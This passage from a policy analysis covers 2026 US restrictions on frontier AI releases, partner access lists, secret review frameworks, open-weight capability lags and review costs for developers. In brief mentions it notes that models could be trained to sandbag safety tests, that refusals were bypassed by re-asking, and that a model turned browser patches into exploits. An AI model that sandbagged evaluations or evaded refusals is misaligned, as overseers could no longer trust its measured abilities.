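Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, a sensible aim after the confusion over Fable, so he also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

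OpenAI seems more likely to have needed government approval for its partners than to have merely notified officials, given that Altman's memo to employees reportedly described approval customer by customer. Axios also reported that OpenAI hadn't expected such a severe restriction. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean either, since a company can share a list and then wait for permission.

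Nobody published the reasons for choosing the 20 or so companies in the preview. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Axios's report named them.

OpenAI said it would add more companies to the preview within a week, and in early July the administration told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. On assumptions like those in the earlier worked example, a single period of restricted access of that length would have almost no lasting effect on competition between customers.

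According to Axios's source, officials justified the restriction by saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was below the company's critical level for cybersecurity. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that tests can't anticipate everything a model might do when people combine it with other tools. The government could reasonably have wanted a couple of weeks to check the model, but it is less clear why it was safe for only 20 companies to use during that time.

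### How voluntary the request was

OpenAI had no legal duty to accept the White House's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is voluntary in name only. Other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic and would expect similar treatment if they refused.

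A rough calculation shows how such a threat could work. Suppose a preview would delay general sales by $V$ days, while refusing it would bring a probability $p$ of an order that stopped all sales for $S$ days. If preview customers bring in little revenue, the developer loses less by complying when

$$V < pS.$$

The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. If OpenAI had expected a suspension to last 18 days, as Fable's did, complying would have lost it fewer sales only if it thought a suspension order was at least 72% likely. But when the preview began, Fable was still unavailable and Commerce had announced no date for its return, so OpenAI could have feared a longer suspension. For a 60-day suspension, a probability of 22% would have been enough. A developer would also have reason to comply if it worried about losing government contracts or about customers who had started to rely on the model. So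 a company can take the possibility of a suspension seriously even if officials neither make nor intend a threat.

Fear probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason for cooperating. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also wanted to help design a permanent process, and had more to gain in those talks by cooperating. The think tank is right that the order on Anthropic made refusal riskier, but it overstates its case by treating OpenAI's cooperation as proof of coercion.

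Some of Trump's allies objected for a different reason. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that the country was abandoning its strategy of winning the AI race through innovation "at our peril". In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that roughly matched Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, he complained that other countries wouldn't follow American rules if Americans slowed themselves down.

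Sacks objects mainly to delay, so his objection applies to a long safety review as much as to a list. He would presumably mind a list less if officials opened it within days, whereas someone worried about favouritism would still want to know who was on it. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky predicted that investors would value AI companies less if officials could delay their best products. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, noted that developers had improved quickly because they kept overtaking each other.

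Support for some government role was also fairly common in the industry. Dan Shipper, whose company sells AI subscriptions, thought it important for the government to be involved. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted clear regulation because companies find it hard to build products under changing rules.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had requested in a different part of the June order. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together. AI developers, security companies, banks and utilities use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice. Engineers from government and industry address repair, the slowest part of Project Glasswing, by deciding which flaws to fix first.

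The White House would not name the companies that had joined the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Officials described the participants only as open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN).

Three days later, CNBC published its disputed report that the administration was taking control of the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. According to The Next Web, one of CNBC's two sources said Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies could use new models.

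The report and the White House's denial don't entirely contradict each other, because the official who denied it was talking about approving model releases, while CNBC's sources were talking about customers. But even the narrower denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post on X when he lifted the controls on Anthropic. He said officials had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

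Gold Eagle has no formal power over access. It carries out section 2(d) of the order and doesn't change the separate process for frontier models in section 3, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* points out. CNBC's source may have been describing a plan, or an informal arrangement in which the same officials handled both jobs.

A good argument for combining the two is that if early access is meant to repair important software, the organisations that do the repairs should get the best tools. Companies would also have a second reason to join, since they might want the model more than they wanted to share information about flaws. However, a bank could come to feel that it had to participate to get early access. It also couldn't easily find out whether it qualified, because companies were unsure how to join the White House's list.

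A company that doesn't know the rules may pay a lobbyist to find out what officials want, as Krueger observed of firms seeking import licences. If it knew the rules, it could improve its security and apply.

### The framework that few people have seen

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for reviewing models and choosing partners. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they finished on time but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. On 4 August, they discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details.

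The companies in that meeting gained an advantage even if all their models still had to go through the review, because they could plan releases around the rules. A smaller developer might not know whether the rules applied to it. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

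In September, more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. The effort was led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Groups like these often disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but people who want tougher reviews and people who fear government control can both object to unpublished rules.

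Some secrecy in this system is justified. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned that developers might game the tests to escape regulation. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them and so appear less capable than it was. Detailed tests of hacking ability might also help attackers. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the length of the exclusive window, the criteria for choosing partners, the name of the official who decides or the way to challenge a refusal.

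Whether to publish the names of partners is a harder question, because a list of organisations with a powerful hacking tool would show criminals where they could steal it. But Anthropic named eleven of its launch partners in April, and the main security companies and operating system makers are already obvious targets. Officials could publish most names and give the rest to congressional committees.

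The White House still hadn't published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A separate accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which companies signed in September, didn't settle those questions.

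It is also unclear whether officials approved the first customers for GPT-6 Astra in September. If they did, they did so less publicly than in June.

### Evidence of discretion and evidence of favouritism

The main restrictions differed in their legal form and in how many people could use the model while they lasted.

| Model | Government's action | Customers during the restriction | Wider access |
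|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export control letter, 12 June | None | General public, 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | The same letter | None at first, then about 100 organisations from 26 June | Controls ended 30 June, but Anthropic kept its own restrictions |
| GPT-5.6 | White House request before launch | About 20 companies | General public, 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | A limited set of organisations from 3 September | OpenAI planned to admit paying users within days |

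Officials had wide discretion. They withdrew a model through a confidential letter, named the organisations that could regain access to it, and delayed a competitor's model with a request. They published no criteria for any of these decisions. Officials in the China tariff programme, by contrast, had to work with published criteria, though these were vague.

It is much harder to show that officials misused this discretion. The best candidate is the treatment of Anthropic, because the company was already fighting the Pentagon. It had wanted limits on military uses of its models. After contract talks failed, the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk in March, and Anthropic sued. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the June directive came from concern about safety or from a wish to crush a company that the administration disliked.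 In early June, before the directive, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use a role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

Anthropic got harsher treatment than OpenAI. The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, and Anthropic had to withdraw a model that customers were already using. OpenAI had better relations with the government and had signed a contract for classified work with the Pentagon. Timing explains some of the difference, since officials learned of the problem with Fable after it went on sale but had a chance to act on GPT-5.6 before it did. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model for similar reasons, restored both of Anthropic's models within three weeks, and invited Anthropic to the August meeting, so they probably weren't trying to destroy the company. The events are consistent with a milder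 hostility, in which officials gave Anthropic less benefit of the doubt because it was a critic, but also with honest alarm about a new kind of model.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it worries about what could happen next. In its hypothetical examples, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. These examples are a good argument for publishing the lists, because nobody outside the government could currently rule them out.

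Even with the names, favouritism would be difficult to prove statistically. Fotak and colleagues needed thousands of applications to measure the effect of donations on tariff exemptions. In a hypothetical case, 100 similar companies want access to a model, half of them have donated to the president's party, and officials admit 20. If donations made no difference, the donors would get 10 places on average, but they would get 12 or more by chance nearly a quarter of the time. They would have to hold about 15 of the 20 places before investigators could confidently rule out chance. A bias of two or three places could be impossible to detect, even if it mattered a great deal to the companies that lost those places.

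Investigators would therefore need records of individual decisions, including the names each developer proposed, the names officials rejected and the reasons they gave. They would also need to know who wanted access and didn't get it. For GPT-5.6 there may be no record of this, because the preview was by invitation.

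## How long an exclusive lead lasts and what exclusion costs

A customer left off an access list can wait for general release, buy a similar model from another developer, or use an open-weight model once one catches up. Researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up and how soon a new model overtakes the leader, so the length of an exclusive lead can be estimated without knowing who was refused access.

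### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted the days since the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

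This method is lenient toward open-weight models. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. If an open-weight model beat an older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points represents

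$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months}.$$

In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It later rated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Mozilla estimated the gap at four months in a report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

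Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train their models to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, though, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical errors can lower the scores.

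Later models haven't clearly changed how long a lead lasts. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Anthropic had released Fable 5 exactly 177 days earlier, on 9 June, so Ergo had probably just matched that model.

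### The lag in hacking ability

Officials restricted models mainly because of their hacking abilities, so the lag in those abilities matters more than the lag in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. The institute had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

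The shorter figure comes from 70 small tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The longer figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than small tasks, and because a model that can hack may still fail a simulation if it loses track of a long plan.

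A good score on one test can be misleading. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's separate index of cyber abilities and placed GLM-5.3 half a year behind closed models.

### Kimi K3

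Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, caused the most alarm among American developers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages and cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave it 57 points on the version of its index then in use. It ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had gone on sale 12 weeks before Kimi K3's release.

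After this release, Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cut its estimate of the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Government testers later published results on hacking that were much worse for Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with the best American ones, tested without their usual safeguards.

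| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. In July, a company could therefore find a good substitute for a restricted model for ordinary office work, but not for finding out whether attackers could exploit a flaw.

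### How long one model stays ahead

Excluded customers can also turn to another closed model. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no later model has led for more than 98 days.

Companies hold the lead longer than individual models do. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, until OpenAI's own o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months without a break. If it had given both models to the same favoured firms first, the switch from o1-mini to o1 wouldn't have helped any other firm. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference could be due to chance, so some of the leads recorded as short actually lasted longer.

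### Comparing the leads with the exclusive windows

The table compares how long the 2026 restrictions lasted with a typical seven-week lead and Epoch's four-month estimate of the open-weight lag. For Fable 5, the longer period runs until the model returned after the government's suspension and includes the three days in June when customers could use it.

| Restriction | Length | Compared with a seven-week lead | Compared with a four-month lag |
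|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview | 13 days | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5's first release | 63 days | 1.3 times | 0.5 times |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5's return | 85 days | 1.7 times | 0.7 times |
| Mythos Preview to open applications for security teams | About 6 months | 3.7 times | 1.5 times |

A thirteen-day wait is short by either standard. A two-month wait is more serious, because another model has usually taken the lead by the time customers get access.

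Open-weight models didn't end either of the general restrictions, since both closed models went on general sale before an open-weight equivalent would normally have arrived. If a developer or government never opened access, open-weight models would limit the effect of excluding firms. Those firms would still stay several months behind, because the closed models would keep improving too. In the worked example with invented numbers, open-weight models would reduce the admitted firms' monthly gain but wouldn't stop their lead from growing.

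Competition between American developers narrowed the lead faster. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and UK AISI counted both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful model that went on sale the same day as GPT-5.5, scored 161.3 on Epoch's index. Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it arrived in June. Fable 5 isn't identical to Mythos Preview, but the scores suggest that customers excluded from Mythos Preview had a comparable model for most work within weeks.

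That alternative is less dependable when the government restricts several developers at once. For a few days at the end of June, the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. Customers still had GPT-5.5, so the loss was small, but it would have grown if both restrictions had lasted through another generation of models.

### What a lag in months leaves out

Two models with similar average scores can differ in how often they hallucinate. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 answered more factual questions correctly than Moonshot's previous model, but the hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. A bank may prefer a slightly weaker model that more often declines to answer instead of hallucinating.

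A company also needs enough computing capacity. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes, the entire memory of about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small firm can pay Moonshot to run the model, but it then has to send its data to a Chinese company. According to TechInformed, the licence requires some other businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but doesn't require this of companies that use it only internally.

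Weaker safeguards make open-weight models more attractive to some excluded defenders, because the models seldom refuse work that resembles an attack. Attackers benefit for the same reason. UK AISI got around DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. The developer also can't monitor or ban someone who runs the model privately.

A sudden jump in capability can also widen the gap between models without changing the lag in months. If an open-weight model matches the leader of four months ago, and a developer then releases a model twice as good as anything before it, the open-weight model is still four months behind by Epoch's method. Its users, however, are now at a much greater disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra may have been such a jump. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking browser software,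 compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 had scored 32% in the government test, but the testers may have used different settings, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Epoch can't measure models that developers keep to themselves or that have too few published results. Its estimate of the lag compares open-weight models with closed models that outsiders have tested, so it probably understates the gap between the models available to the public and those available to a developer's own staff.

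The lag may also depend on open access, which a list of trusted customers would end. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and said that the weak hacking results lend the accusation some support. Those results may be weak because Anthropic's public models refuse to write attacks, so a copier could learn almost everything except that. If the accusation is true, restricting the best models to trusted customers would slow the competitors that are supposed to limit the restriction's effects. Estimates of the lag based on years of open sales would then be too short.

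### What access is worth

Better AI doesn't necessarily produce more of what customers want. A programmer may write far more code with it, but people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users.

The value of exclusive access also depends on what excluded firms can use instead. They still have AI, just not the newest model, so early access probably adds much less output than AI as a whole does. But a small advantage can be worth a lot if it wins customers from a competitor. For example, software companies that all adopt the same tool may write more code without any of them gaining users, while a company that has the tool to itself may take users from the rest. A study of AI use in general can't show how often this happens, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what exclusive access is worth.

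The clearest sign of the value of access is in software security. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The increase followed the partners' early access, but GPT-5.5 was also on sale by then, so the increase is better evidence that strong models find flaws than that a firm needs exclusive use of one.

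Excluded firms also save some money by using older or open-weight models. UK AISI compared two models on small hacking tasks that both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, though real costs may differ. A firm without the latest closed model may be no worse off for routine work, but the saving doesn't help with tasks that only the restricted model can do.

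### Documented costs of exclusion

The best-documented loss came from the suspension of Fable 5, which cut off both American and foreign customers who were already using it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the sales or working hours those customers lost.

The main documented disadvantage for foreign governments and companies is delay. Australia reportedly waited about two months for access to Mythos Preview, roughly as long as the public waited for Fable 5. That is a long time for a government trying to repair its systems before attackers have similar tools, but there is no public evidence that the wait led to a successful attack.

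Small firms and independent researchers could still use AI in general, but they lost access to some functions, mainly the advanced cybersecurity functions that Anthropic and OpenAI reserved for approved organisations. The loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the flaws they would have found with them.

The repairs that listed defenders make may also create new dangers for those left off the list. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave the open-weight GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. The experiment doesn't show that any attackers have done this.

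### How excluded users and countries have responded

In July, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both views are plausible, but Hugging Face has unusually skilled engineers, so its success is weak evidence that an ordinary hospital could do the same.

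Other moves away from American models are mostly predictions so far. Axios expects companies and governments to choose cheaper models they can run themselves, and says the United States can't stop them. That is likely for some work, but customers would have reason to choose a cheaper model even without restrictions on American ones. To show that access lists cause such moves, researchers would need to find customers who switched because they couldn't get the model they wanted.

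Foreign customers may also face new restrictions on Chinese models. Z.ai decided on its own to limit GLM-5.3 at first to selected security partners in controlled environments. It published the model about two weeks later, so the exclusive period was about as long as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6. Chinese officials have also reportedly discussed restricting the country's best models.

If China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, people excluded from American models would have to wait longer for a substitute. In Raschka's December comparison, Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two models are too few for a reliable forecast, and American companies might publish better models if Chinese competition disappeared. But they would have less reason to publish anything, because much of the pressure to publish comes from China. Models already downloaded would keep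 working but would fall further behind each month.

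## Whether safety review also favours large firms

People who prefer safety review to access lists argue that it leaves the market open, which is true for customers, since any of them may use a model that passes. But developers must get a model through review before they can sell it, so a developer that can't afford the process is shut out of the market, as it would be if officials had left it off a list. Drug regulation gives some reason to worry that review would favour large firms, because innovation became more concentrated in large companies as the cost of approval rose.

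### What a review costs

Most of the cost of a review doesn't depend on how many customers a developer has. The developer needs staff to write a safety policy, test the model for dangerous abilities, keep records and answer regulators. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes about as much work for a model with a thousand users as for one with a billion.

Outside testers charge fees and may be in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a system of federal rules was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk or who would do the testing. Most of the necessary institutions didn't exist yet. Until they do, a start-up may have to wait behind large developers that employ testers all year.

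A delay is also harder on a start-up. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is under review has to pay salaries and computing bills without any sales.

A review can also cover how well a developer protects its trained parameters from theft, and this security may be the most expensive part. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is replacing some software from other companies with its own code, partly for security. Few start-ups could write their own replacements.

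### One review, three developers

Developers don't seem to have published what a full review costs, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer releases one new model a year. The review requires 25 extra employees at $300,000 each, $3.5 million for outside testers and $4 million for security, for a total of $15 million. It also delays the model's release by 30 days.

Let $F$ be the fixed cost, $B$ the developer's annual budget, $D$ the delay in days and $r$ the share of its spending that older products cover during the delay. The review then uses up a share $s$ of the annual budget:

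$$s = \frac{F}{B} + (1-r)\frac{D}{365}$$

The table assumes that older products cover 90% of the large developer's spending, half of the medium one's and none of the small one's.

| Developer's annual budget | Fixed cost | 30-day delay | Total share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion | 1.5% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| $60 million | 25% | 8.2% | 33% |

The small developer's burden is about 36 times the large developer's. Fixed costs make up three-quarters of the small developer's burden, so a faster review would help it much less than an exemption would. Most of the large developer's burden comes from delay, which is consistent with the industry's effort to shorten the government's review from 90 days to 14.

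However, a company with $60 million a year probably couldn't build a frontier model anyway. California's law on frontier models applies to developers that use more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train one. A chip of the kind that was common in 2024 does roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second, and renting one costs about $2 an hour. Training at California's threshold would therefore take

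$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 70 \text{ million chip-hours},$$

or about $140 million. The invented review would add 11% to that, before any cost of delay. This is a real burden, but computing is a much bigger barrier to a new competitor.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the strictest duties at $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of California's. Training at that level would cost about $14 million at the same prices, so a $15 million review would roughly double the cost of the model. As chips improve, fixed thresholds like these will also affect smaller and smaller companies.

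### What a size threshold changes

Lawmakers can exempt small developers. If the review in the example applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, its fixed cost would be at most 3% of a covered company's revenue.

An exemption can give companies just below the threshold a reason not to grow. Suppose a company has revenue of $490 million and earns 40 cents of profit on each additional dollar. If its revenue rises to $510 million, it earns $8 million more but has to pay $15 million for the review. It breaks even only when revenue reaches about $528 million. A company in a slow-growing industry might stay small to avoid this cost, as some firms do to avoid labour laws. In AI the problem is probably minor, because a company whose revenue doubles every year would get from $490 million to $528 million in less than six weeks.

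More seriously, revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A revenue threshold would exempt such a company even if it built the world's most capable model. A threshold based on computing power would cover it, but could also cover a university consortium or a small open-source laboratory. Lawmakers could combine the two tests, as California's did, but any exemption that protects small competitors also leaves some models with less scrutiny.

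### The licensing proposals of 2023

The argument about review and competition began before the restrictions of 2026. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license developers of models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also said that the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source projects. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the same subcommittee that he recommended safety tests for powerful new models.

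*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea, proposing safety standards, a register of frontier developers and a way to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, and keep monitoring it after release. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper acknowledged that licensing could reduce competition and that companies might capture the regulator.

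In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2023) warned that licensing could strengthen the largest companies, particularly if the government relied on them for technical knowledge. They also doubted that audits would work unless someone supervised the auditors, who have reason to please the companies that pay them.

Licensing companies, rather than testing individual models, is the review proposal most likely to protect established developers. It restricts who may sell models, much as an access list restricts who may use them, and a new company might have to prove that it is trustworthy before it has built anything.

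OpenAI's later behaviour is some evidence against the view that it wanted such a barrier. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, complains that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within 15 months. A company that expected to profit from strict rules would presumably have kept supporting them. But OpenAI might still have wanted rules that burdened its competitors more than itself.

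### What four laws require

Laws passed since then have mostly avoided licences. All four in the table make developers responsible for the risks of their own models.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Main duties | Relief for smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Revenue above $500 million and a model above $10^{26}$ calculations | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties |
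| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue threshold | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, register with the state | Exemption below the threshold |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Revenue above $500 million | Pay for an independent audit every year | No audit below the threshold |
| EU AI Act | Models that pose a "systemic risk", normally above $10^{25}$ calculations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Simpler compliance for small firms, but no revenue threshold |

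None of these laws names the organisations that may use a model. The EU comes closest. Its AI Act lets police use live facial recognition in public only for certain purposes, usually with permission from a court or an independent authority. This restricts how police use the technology, but any force can apply for permission. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lists limiting access to "vetted users" as an example of a safety measure. A developer could cite the code to justify an access list, but would still choose the users itself and could use other safeguards instead.

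New York's registration requirement applies to sellers. It could become a licence if officials could refuse registration for vague reasons, but it is mainly a way for the state to find out which companies it has to supervise.

California's law also leaves room for open-weight models. It requires large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased" parameters, so they can still publish a model's parameters. A law that required developers to keep all parameters secret would ban even safe open-weight models.

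Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that the bill targeted companies with highly capable models to keep the burden off smaller ones. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law required little new work from it. Its support would have been more suspicious if small competitors had needed to do the same work.

However, the small burden of these state laws is weak evidence about how a strict review would affect competition. The laws mostly require companies to publish information, report incidents or hire auditors, and they don't require a model to pass an official test before release.

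### Amodei's principles

Amodei has asked for stricter rules. In June, he compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail a test (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

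Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and officials could block both commercial releases and internal use. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that there should be a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had lost two models to a confidential letter in June, so it has reason to want this protection. A small developer would need it even more, because it has fewer lawyers and less access to officials.

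Placing evaluators inside companies would burden small developers more than large ones. Two evaluators with employee-like access would hardly be noticeable among thousands of staff, but would be a large presence in a laboratory of twenty.

A limit on internal use, by contrast, could help smaller competitors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This would reduce the head start developers get from using their own models before anyone else. If "significantly more capable" means better than any existing model, the rule would slow the leader but not the companies catching up.

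Anthropic itself plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

Amodei's interests are mixed. He argues that Anthropic can influence other companies' safety practices more if it leads the industry, which gives him a reason to want it to stay ahead. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), so it has new investors who want it to grow. But Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules, which a company that mainly wanted protection wouldn't ask for.

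Critics had already accused Amodei of trying to suppress competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that stricter regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. In August, David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that some people in Silicon Valley think all regulation leads to regulatory capture, others think it limits corporate power, and both views are too simple. He has also repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that don't work at the frontier, according to Lawfare.

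### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had privately shown to lawmakers. The bill was weaker than the principles Amodei published in an essay the following month. The table draws on Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* for the bill, and on Stanton and InfoCom for the essay.

| Issue | Draft bill | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|
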